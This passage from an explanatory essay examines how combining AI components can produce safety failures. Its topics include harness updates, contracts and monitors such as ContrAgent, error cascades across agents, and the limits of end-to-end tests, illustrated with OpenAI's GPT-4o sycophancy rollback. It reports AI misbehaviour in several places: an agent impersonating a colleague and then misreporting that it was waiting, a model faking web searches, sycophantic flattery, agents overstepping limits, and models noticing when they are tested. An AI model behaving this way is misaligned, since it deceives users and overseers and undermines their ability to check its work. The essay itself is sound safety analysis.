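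Much of this gap comes from the mix of actions tested, so it does not prove that good components can form an unsafe system. The 324 actions included 49 from ordinary tasks, on which Gemini scored 100%, and 58 from the tasks with traps, on which it scored 50%. Anyone who had looked only at those 58 would have expected little help from it. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the situations that mislead the agent are also hard for guardrails to recognise. This resembles the blind spot shared by a chatbot and a filter built on the same model, although here the agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guardrail came from Google.

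### Updates that fail only in combination

To rule out that kind of explanation, an experimenter must show that each component is safe in the same situation where the combination fails. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for agent harnesses in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. A harness is the software around a model that determines its inputs, memory and available actions. Some agents now update their own harnesses as they learn from earlier tasks, for example by saving a new memory, rewriting a prompt or building a tool.

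Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to different components by running the same request on the agent with neither update, with each update alone and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still able to do the task. A failure was a safety violation that appeared only with both updates. They also examined the record of the run for evidence that the combination caused the violation. In the formula, Y00, Y10 and Y01 are all 0 for an eligible pair, and a failure makes Y11 equal to 1.

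In one banking example, an AI agent receives two updates. One adds Bob to the list of authorised people in the agent's prompt, and the other adds a bank account to its memory. Authorised people may use the accounts the agent knows about, so Bob can now use this one, although neither update was meant to give him access.

Zhang and colleagues used three existing safety benchmarks as test environments. On two of them, they also tested groups of three updates, but only groups in which every single update and every pair had been safe.

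| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible triples | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Errors can also grow as successive agents pass them on, but in these 43 pairs and 18 triples there was no violation to pass on until every update in the combination was active. The updates came from ordinary methods for improving agents, not from an attacker. The triples are particularly hard for evaluators to catch, because someone who tested every pair would still have missed them. Testers can search for bad combinations systematically, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of updates.

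The percentages are much less informative than the existence of the failures. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one banking task, a refund calculation, and the updates came from a pool of eleven, so the 22 failures are far from independent. An agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so an update that seemed safe alone might have caused a violation on another run. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have detected the problem.

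Testing the updates separately was still worthwhile. On AgentDojo, simpler tests excluded 443 of 600 pairs because the original agent was unsafe, a single update was unsafe, or an update stopped the agent from doing its job. That left 157 eligible pairs. Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that checks certain combinations of updates just before the agent acts on them, and it stopped 40 of the 43 failing pairs.

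### When contracts between components can guarantee safety

Engineers use assume-guarantee verification to draw conclusions about a whole system from separately checked parts. If this method worked for AI in general, it would considerably weaken the second premise. Each component has a contract that states what its surroundings must provide (the assumption) and what the component will do if they provide it (the guarantee).

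*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The agent's contract assumes that a policy service will supply valid information about what the agent may refund, and guarantees that refunds will stay within that limit. If the policy service's own contract guarantees valid information, the agent's assumption is met, and one can conclude without testing the two together that refunds will stay within the limit. The same reasoning applies to a longer chain, as long as each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

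This method can handle Spera's example. A proof that F never happens would need a contract for the agent with capability A which assumes that nothing connected to it has capability B. Connecting the other agent would break that assumption, so the proof would fail before anyone switched the system on. This is consistent with Spera's result, because under the contract the component is safe only in certain surroundings, and somebody has to check those surroundings.

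*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out what that check involves when one agent hands work to another:

- The first agent's output must be of a type that the second can accept.
- That output, together with the agreed conditions for the handover, must satisfy everything the second agent assumes.
- The first agent's rules must not allow anything that the second agent's rules prohibit.
- If the first agent has to recover from an error, it must end up in a state that still suits the second.

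A guarantee that holds only with a certain probability has traditionally also required that, after a successful handover, the second agent's chance of keeping its contract does not depend on whether the first kept its own. Two agents built on the same model could easily break this condition. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* is about how to provide such guarantees without it.

Other results make the problem easier by restricting the system. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) relies on a standard proof that safety monitors can work side by side if each watches a separate set of events. But if one of the retailer's monitors watches what agents read and another watches what they send, neither can enforce the rule "do not send out an address you have read" without banning either reading or sending addresses altogether. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent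 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that contracts for individual agents can keep a whole group safe, but it covers agents with formally specified states and actions, which a conversation in English does not have.

For language models, contracts work best on rules about tool calls, the requests through which an agent acts on other software, because a program can read the amount of a refund or the recipient of an email without interpreting what the model meant. Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a system that checks each call against such rules and blocks those that break them. They tested it on customer service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel. With ContrAgent, the agent avoided 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32%, while its success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the prompt instead led the agent to avoid 94% of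 forbidden tasks, but its success on permitted tasks fell to 64%.

ContrAgent did less well where the harm was in the text. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, it cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks aimed only to make the agent write a particular reply. The tests also covered only contracts for single agents, and Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards combining contracts.

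*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Before an agent can use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect the contract, and a separate program checks the proof. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The paper proves that such rules hold for any agent, even one an attacker controls.

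Their proof makes no assumptions about the agent, but it assumes that the tools behave as formally described and that the agent can act on the outside world only through them. The contract also relies on a language model to rate hotels. The parties agree on the model and prompt in advance, and the model's rating counts as true under the contract. If the model gives a terrible hotel an 8, the agent can book it without breaking any rule. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot fix errors in the contract's terms. So far, their construction covers one agent under one contract.

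When a guarantee can't be certain, a contract can specify the probability that it holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a care robot directed by a language model. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, another checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions in the building, and a third controls its movements. If each layer's guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, because the periods when any of them fails add up to at most 3% of the time.

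This bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently. If they all fail on the same occasions, the robot is unsafe on fewer occasions than if they fail at different times. With a backup filter, overlapping failures make the system less safe, because the filter is useful only if it works when the chatbot fails.

The 99% is hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues explain that each step an agent takes depends on the text before it, so the steps in a run are not the independent samples that standard statistical methods require. Updating the model means estimating the probabilities again, and they can also drift as the robot's surroundings change. The framework does not yet cover several agents working together, where many of the interactions would occur.

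Contracts can therefore prevent dangerous combinations when a program can check the rule and detect every event the rule depends on. In the workplace mental health chatbot, a contract could forbid any component from filing a formal report without a human's approval, and a program on the company's server could enforce this whatever the AI service returned. A rule to escalate only when the employee is in crisis would be much weaker, because the program would have to rely on the AI service's assessment, and a mistaken assessment would satisfy the contract. Even the rule about reports would be written only if someone knew that a chat about feeling overwhelmed could lead to a formal report.

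## How errors grow, shrink or change along a chain

Neumann and Singh's third premise is that effects can change as they pass along a chain. In experiments, many errors fade before they reach the end, while others change into forms that are harder to recognise. The usual worry is that errors accumulate, making a chain of fairly reliable parts unreliable as a whole. A short calculation makes this look almost certain, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

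### Five steps that each work 95% of the time

Suppose a task takes five steps and each one goes right 95% of the time. All five go right in 77% of runs (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure is 60%.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that nothing downstream repairs an error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formally states the second assumption for chains of language models under attack: the final result is wrong if and only if at least one model in the chain was wrong. If later models can repair some errors, the 23% of runs that contain an error is an upper limit on the share of wrong results.

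The usual success rate of 77% assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever failed in the same run, to 95%, if all five always failed together, so 77% is close to the worst case. As with the care robot's three layers, overlapping failures mean that fewer runs go wrong.

A bigger problem is that testers usually measure the 95% on good input, and a step that handles 95% of clean documents may do much worse on text that an earlier step has garbled. The calculation also assumes that the chain succeeds whenever every step does, but the harness updates that failed only in combination are a counterexample. A real chain could therefore do worse than 75%, or better than 95% if later steps repair errors.

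### How explanations degrade between companies

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of error that each step can enlarge or reduce. Its example is a hiring tool built from several companies' models. One model reads CVs, another extracts the relevant text, a third predicts how good a candidate is, and the last recommends whether to hire. An employer using the tool might have to explain a rejection.

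An explanation here is a set of numbers showing how much a slight change to each detail of the application would change the recommendation. A company can estimate these numbers by running hundreds or thousands of slightly altered applications through its own model. Doing this for every upstream model would be expensive, so each company combines its supplier's explanation with its own. Every estimate contains some error because it comes from a sample.

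Let d be the number of companies in the chain, e_d the expected squared error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream, and e₁ the error in the final explanation. "Error" means the distance from the explanation that someone with access to the whole system would calculate. Hopkins and colleagues prove that

e₁ ≤ g^(d−1) × e_d + a × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(d−2))

Each handover multiplies the existing error by at most a growth factor g, and each company then adds new error of at most a constant a. The table gives the upper bound on the error when the starting error and a are both 0.01.

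| Growth factor | Five companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

Hopkins and colleagues say their result shows that a chain can amplify error exponentially with its length. This is true when g is above 1. When g is below 1, the original error shrinks at each handover, and the total error levels off as the chain gets longer.

In their proof, the growth factor g is the square of how strongly a model's output can react to a change in its input, plus a term for the noise in the estimates. A model that at least halves every change contributes no more than 0.25 to g, so a chain of such models with careful estimates would have a g below 1. Less noise also reduces a, which gives companies a practical way to improve their explanations.

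The formula gives an upper bound, and Hopkins and colleagues construct a chain whose error reaches it exactly. Other chains may stay well below it. The proof also assumes that the errors average to zero and that the noise at one company is independent of everything upstream. Companies that all used the same flawed method would violate these assumptions.

Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains of small neural networks, including branching ones in which a model receives input from several others. They ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each. As the chains became longer or wider, the combined explanations differed more in direction from those calculated with full access. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation also consistently had to change more to reverse the decision than one who followed the full-access explanation.

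The networks were trained on artificial data, and Hopkins and colleagues note that even untrained networks would have been enough for their purpose. The simulation therefore illustrates how errors in explanations combine, but it can't show how large those errors are in real hiring tools. A bad explanation doesn't make the hiring decision any worse, but in this example it harms an applicant who spends months improving the wrong thing.

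### An upstream choice that leaves a trace without being passed on

Hopkins and colleagues' second study concerns fine-tuning, in which a company trains a supplier's model further on its own data. The models had to distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs with backgrounds of water or land. The background represented a sensitive characteristic such as race, because it was correlated with the correct answer but should not affect the model's answer.

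They first trained base models under fairness requirements of varying strength. One required the model to answer "water bird" equally often for both backgrounds, and another required it to make false positive errors equally often. They then fine-tuned each base model under a second fairness requirement, which could differ from the first. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

Hopkins and colleagues prove for a simplified model that fine-tuning can undo the supplier's requirement, but that the requirement still restricts what the downstream company can achieve. In the experiment, too, a stronger supplier requirement worsened the best combinations of accuracy and fairness available downstream. The supplier's choice of requirement affected those combinations more than the downstream company's own choice did.

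An evaluator who checked only whether the fine-tuned model still met the supplier's requirement would miss this effect. The downstream company might miss it too, since it would see a disappointing trade-off and could easily blame its own data. It may not know what the supplier required, or which other models and datasets influenced the supplier's model.

The experimenters fine-tuned only the final layer of each network, which left the downstream company little room to change what the base model had learned. Retraining the whole network might weaken the effect. Hopkins and colleagues also stress that the result is not an argument against upstream fairness requirements, because a supplier's choice to impose none also has downstream effects.

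### Language models that revise one another's answers

Several studies from 2026 follow errors, mostly hallucinations (claims that a model makes without support), through chains of language models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models in turn answer questions on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all earlier answers and wrote a new version. They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (the maximum) by comparing it with reference facts and asking another language model to judge it.

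In the 250 chains of two models, the average score fell from 0.41 in the first answer to 0.35 in the last. In the 250 chains of three, it fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next one, and the table shows what happened to them.

| Change from one answer to the next | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Error corrected | 35.2% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
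| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or wrongly removed | 3.8% |
| Meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors therefore shrank much more often than they grew. The revisions also lowered factual accuracy in the three-model chains from 0.789 to 0.769. A model can lower its hallucination score by deleting claims, and some of the deleted claims were true.

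The drop in the main experiment may be due more to the choice of models than to later models correcting earlier answers. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. For example, LLaMA's overall score matches the final score of the three-model chains to six decimal places. If LLaMA hallucinates less than GPT-5.3, the score would have fallen even if LLaMA had ignored the earlier answers.

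A further test of all six orders of the three models partly resolves this. GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.42 when it wrote first to 0.33 or 0.34 when it wrote last, so seeing the other models' answers seems to have helped it. The best order, with LLaMA last, ended at 0.26. Jamshidi and colleagues report that later rewriting made hallucination worse when LLaMA wrote first. Whether the same three components reduce errors or add to them can therefore depend on their order.

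Besides short chains of two or three models, the paper's experimental design lists chains of five and seven models and chains with deliberately inserted errors, but the paper reports no results for the longer chains or those with inserted errors. It offers a formula in which hallucination settles at a stable level as a chain gets longer, provided that each model passes on less error than it receives. It is still unknown whether real models keep meeting that condition over seven steps.

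### Inserting errors on purpose

Natural errors are hard to follow because nobody knows in advance where they are. Researchers can avoid this problem with error injection, which means running a task normally, running it again with a known error inserted at one point, and comparing the two runs. The rest of the set-up is the same, so later differences probably come from the inserted error, although some will be due to chance because language models' outputs vary from run to run.

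The inserted error has to be believable. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserts a wrong value in a format that the tool accepts, so no error message reveals it. At the furniture retailer, this could be a real order number that belongs to another customer. The paper also cites work that questions how much error injection can prove. One reason for doubt is that inserted errors may be easier or harder to catch than those a system makes by itself.

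In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong numbers into a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The first agent copies figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report and the fourth reviews it without access to the filings. In their illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong number to calculate an 8.3% increase. The third attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the report, calling it well reasoned.

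By the end, the wrong number has become an explanation of events that didn't happen that way. Someone with the filings could have caught the original number in seconds, but the final paragraph takes longer to check because the reader has to trace the story back to the figure.

Many inserted errors did not get that far. In a version of the chain with no checks, 92% were still present after the second agent, 66% after the third and 61% at the end. In a separate run with a different model, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims at every stage. It caught 72% of the errors after the first agent and 51% after the last. They conclude that errors become harder to detect further along the chain. Part of the decline in detection may be harmless, since GPT-4o could not flag a number that an agent had already dropped.

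Detection also depended on which errors the experimenters chose. They changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Five models that looked for the errors at the first stage caught 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts, many of which were plausible for a company of that size.

Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check after each agent, which compared numbers with reliable data and passed corrections on. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors survived, against 58.4% when the same check ran once at the end. This difference exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. However, in about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the right one did not replace it, and the reports received lower ratings for quality.

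This experiment also tests whether the miss rates of successive checks can be multiplied. The three checks between agents missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% would get past all three, but 23.1% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between their prediction and the number of surviving errors to details such as rounding and changed number formats. A more basic reason is that the checks were not independent. The first check missed about 85 errors and the other two caught only about 5 of those, so all three together did barely better than the first alone.

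### Predicting the whole from tests of the parts

If errors faded or grew in a regular way, an evaluator could measure each component's response and calculate how an error would change along the chain. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a method called REPA, which compares runs with and without an inserted error to measure how much a change in each agent's input alters its output. If one agent passes on half of any change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the predicted effect at the end is 40% of the original. REPA does this for four kinds of error at once, allows one kind to turn into another, and adds up the effects when an error can reach the final answer by several routes.

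Yu and colleagues tested the method on six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output responded to inserted errors and compared the ranking with REPA's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final effect from the initial error and ignores the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47, so using information about those agents improved the predictions.

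REPA was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, while direct regression was off by 0.25 or 0.26. In another test on ten subject areas, it ranked effects well for questions about photosynthesis but misjudged their size by an average of 0.39. An evaluator could use such a method to decide which parts of a system to examine first, but not to certify that an effect is small enough to ignore.

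The method can also help with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six systems and used REPA to choose one to restore. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the intact systems.

Three limitations give reason to expect worse results elsewhere. All the agents ran on Qwen models. The language model that scored the changes received labels describing the inserted errors, although it was told not to treat the labels as evidence. REPA also assumes that effects are additive, so it cannot represent an interaction between two errors that reach an agent together.

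In the same experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on where an error entered. When Yu and colleagues gave a factual error to a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, it fell by 16 to 27 points. The second case is closer to a common cause than to a cascade, because the agents didn't need to pass the error to one another. At the furniture retailer, a mistake in a returns policy that the chatbot, the filter and the review staff all consult could do much more harm than the same mistake in one model's answer.

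The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent systems when all agents received the error. The loss depended on how the agents were arranged. Among the examples that Yu and colleagues highlight, a system with a feedback loop lost the least accuracy, falling from 34% to 28%. Another system using the same model, in which agents exchanged messages freely, fell from 38% to 8%.

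### A feedback loop in a simulated clinic

In that experiment, the system with a feedback loop held up well. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) reaches a very different result for a simulated medical practice where five AI tools handle scheduling, documentation, medical coding, billing and referrals. The simulation covers 1,000 artificial patients and takes the tools' error rates from published studies, including a 28% error rate in judging how urgently patients need care.

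The paper measures the outcome with an amplification factor. A factor of 1 means the tools' errors add up, a lower factor means they partly cancel, and a higher factor means the total error exceeds their sum.

| Tools in the simulation | Amplification factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| All five, no feedback loop | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| All five, referrals feed back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

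The five tools without a loop were almost exactly additive, so length alone did not cause amplification. The paper therefore recommends that regulators concentrate on feedback loops. It links the result to Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

This conclusion follows largely from how the simulation works, because the modeller decides that a loop exists and how strongly one round affects the next. In the simplest kind of loop, a fixed share of the error returns each round and adds to the total. If 55% returns, the total approaches 2.2 times the original error, and if 20% returns, it approaches 1.25 times. A loop that counteracted errors, for example because staff moved forward patients who had been wrongly delayed, would bring the total below the original.

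The narrow ranges in the table reflect only random variation across 100 runs of the same simulation. They would be just as narrow if the assumed loop were much stronger than in any real clinic. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim that a loop can matter more than the number of tools than for the specific factor of 2.2. Estimating the factor for a real practice would require measuring how often a wrong referral changes the schedule and how that change affects later referrals.

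### Whether later components correct earlier ones

Errors don't grow in every chain. Much of this evidence supports the objection to studying cascades that later components often correct earlier errors. Over half of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues followed became more accurate or less misleading from one answer to the next. A single misinformed agent did little damage in Yu and colleagues' systems, and nearly 40% of the numbers Singh and Pawar inserted disappeared without any special checks.

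This objection doesn't refute the third premise, which says only that effects change. If a chain corrected most errors, a company that tested its components separately and multiplied their success rates would overestimate the risk. It might then spend money on a safeguard it didn't need, or remove a component that was correcting another's errors. The objection does weaken the case for urgency, because if most chains made errors smaller, evaluators could reasonably spend their time on other problems.

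How reliably a later component corrects errors depends on whether it has the information it needs. *CLAIRE* (2026) describes a system that fills in healthcare administration forms and checks the entries against the evidence supplied with each case. In 2,000 simulated cases designed to strain these checks, the system caught and corrected problems in 65% before the final check, and no errors remained that the final check could recognise. When the evidence was missing, the system held the case for staff. Singh and Pawar's reviewing agent had no filings to compare the report with, so it could judge only whether the report was internally consistent.

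Errors can persist even when a system has evidence against them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, so there was usually time to correct them.

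Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the problem and fixed it. The study therefore can't show how often correction works, and is more useful for showing how it fails. Another limitation is that a language model, Claude, did the labelling.

One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. Anyone looking at the account would have noticed the strange name change, but the later messages contained only an ordinary-looking report about a slow colleague.

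Safety components can also start such a chain. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written, which made the interrupted task look complete. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so identifying them did not depend on Claude's judgement. In most of these runs, the people who originally labelled the failures blamed a different agent.

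## Why testing the finished product is not enough

The fourth premise of Neumann and Singh's argument is that end-to-end tests are not enough. The strongest objection is that these tests run the finished application with every component in place, so if components combine badly, or an error grows as it passes through them, the result should show up in the test. An evaluator could therefore accept everything so far and still see no reason to look inside the chain.

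### What end-to-end tests capture

End-to-end testers don't need to list a system's components or the ways they interact. OpenAI's always-on agents overstepped their limits more often after ten intervening tasks than after five, and the testers could measure this without knowing which component was responsible. Errors that later components correct don't affect the final score, so testers don't waste time on them.

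The best current evidence for this approach comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and cut each one off after a user message. They had a newer model write the next reply and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For several GPT-5 models, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

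When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method uses prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On the kinds of misbehaviour both methods cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%. An audit of simulated replies would also have revealed a problem nobody was looking for, which was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

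Realistic conversations also help because models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The method has limits even in the setting it was designed for. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It generates only one reply per conversation, and the study excluded all business customers and any conversations with file attachments. A company also needs a stock of recent conversations, which the furniture retailer would not have until a few months after its first launch.

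### Rare combinations

Suppose three things must coincide before the retailer's chatbot does something dangerous: the memory contains an old dispute (1 session in 20), the search software retrieves a policy that has just changed (1 in 20), and the customer writes in a language other than English (1 in 25). None of these is unusual, but if they occur independently, all three coincide in only 1 in 10,000 sessions.

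The chance that a random sample of n sessions includes the combination at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 sessions, this is about 9.5%. The table also gives the chance of seeing a failure if the combination causes one only a tenth of the time, which may well happen with a language model.

| Test sessions | Chance that the combination appears | Chance of a failure, if 1 in 10 appearances causes one |
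|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A test that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 sessions produce no failure, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The combination arises in about 1 in 10,000 sessions, a thirtieth of that rate.

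For a small shop, a problem in 1 of 10,000 sessions might not matter much. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025. If each had just one session a week, 50,000 of them would meet the combination every week. Large companies can run larger tests, but these can miss rarer failures in the same way. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of catching it is again about 9.5%.

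Statistical forecasting can estimate some of the risks that a small test misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a harmful answer, even when the model's answer in the test was harmless. A few queries are much riskier than the rest. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n reaches, then −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risks among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

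This works only if the test queries come from the same mix as real use. The chatbot calculation depends on the same assumption, which testers often violate. If every test session starts with an empty memory, the dangerous combination cannot appear however many sessions they run, and the results will show no trend towards it that they could extrapolate. Real use also changes after a test. Williams and colleagues note that past conversations may not resemble future ones because of world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits.

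Agents that act on other software are harder still to test realistically. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, but it may behave differently with crude imitations of those systems. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. They then showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Choosing what to give the simulator required knowing that these things affected the agent.

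### Finding the cause

Suppose the chatbot promises a customer a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. The database may contain an old policy, or the search software may have retrieved the wrong passage. The memory may have included an exception that staff once made, or a template may have cut off the sentence with the conditions. Each cause needs a different repair, but the final reply is the same in every case.

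Besides looking at individual replies, a tester can restore the previous version of one component at a time and repeat the test. Williams and colleagues did something similar with their worst forecast. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they changed the source of the conversations and the software environment separately. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

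Swapping components can mislead testers when the components interact. If a failure needs both a new memory and a new search program, restoring either old version makes it disappear, and the tester may blame whichever she tried first. If either is enough to cause the failure, restoring one at a time changes nothing, and she may conclude that neither is responsible. Williams and colleagues also found that errors from their two sources could partly cancel, in which case correcting only one would have made the forecast worse. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since six components with an old and a new version each can form 64 systems.

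Swapping components also works only if the tester can change them. The retailer can rewrite its system prompt in a minute, but it can't restore last month's version of a guardrail that the model's developer runs. Logs of what each component received and returned could narrow the search without any swapping, if someone keeps and shares them.

A company can also stop a failure without explaining it by restoring the last version of the whole system that worked, as OpenAI did in 2025.

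### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chain was roughly this:

1. OpenAI prepared several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial separately.
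2. It combined them in one model. Part of the training rewarded the model for responses that scored well, and the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
3. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
4. The model became more agreeable, and in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effect worse.
5. The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the company launched it.

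OpenAI presents the second and third steps as an early assessment. It believes that the changes were decisive in combination, but its account does not compare versions with and without each change. The update is therefore a plausible example of an interaction effect, but weaker evidence for one than the harness updates that Zhang and colleagues tested separately and together.

OpenAI had run automatic evaluations of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety evaluations that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experts had also talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

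Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite positive quantitative results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test failed to catch the problem even though it was an end-to-end test with real users. In such tests, OpenAI measures the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a test that counts approval, even if its answers have become worse in other ways. The test therefore shared a weakness with the model it was checking, much like a filter built on the same model as the chatbot it protects.

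The problem was not rare either, since OpenAI could see that something was wrong within two days of the full rollout. Running more sessions of the same test would not have helped, because the behaviour was already appearing in the test and OpenAI was not measuring it.

OpenAI could have exposed the problem before launch by testing the combined model in conversations with users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and comparing its replies with those of the previous version. To find the cause, it could have trained further versions that each left out one of the changes, and tested them on the same conversations. This would have cost much more, because each version has to be trained separately.

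Proposing the first test takes little hindsight, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Singling out this particular combination of changes takes more, because each had looked harmless. Hindsight also makes the testers' doubts easier to take seriously, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier models that turned out to be fine.

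OpenAI began the repair before anyone had a full explanation. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good. Restoring the earlier model also removed any useful changes in the update, and to reintroduce them safely OpenAI would need to know which changes had caused the problem.

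### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

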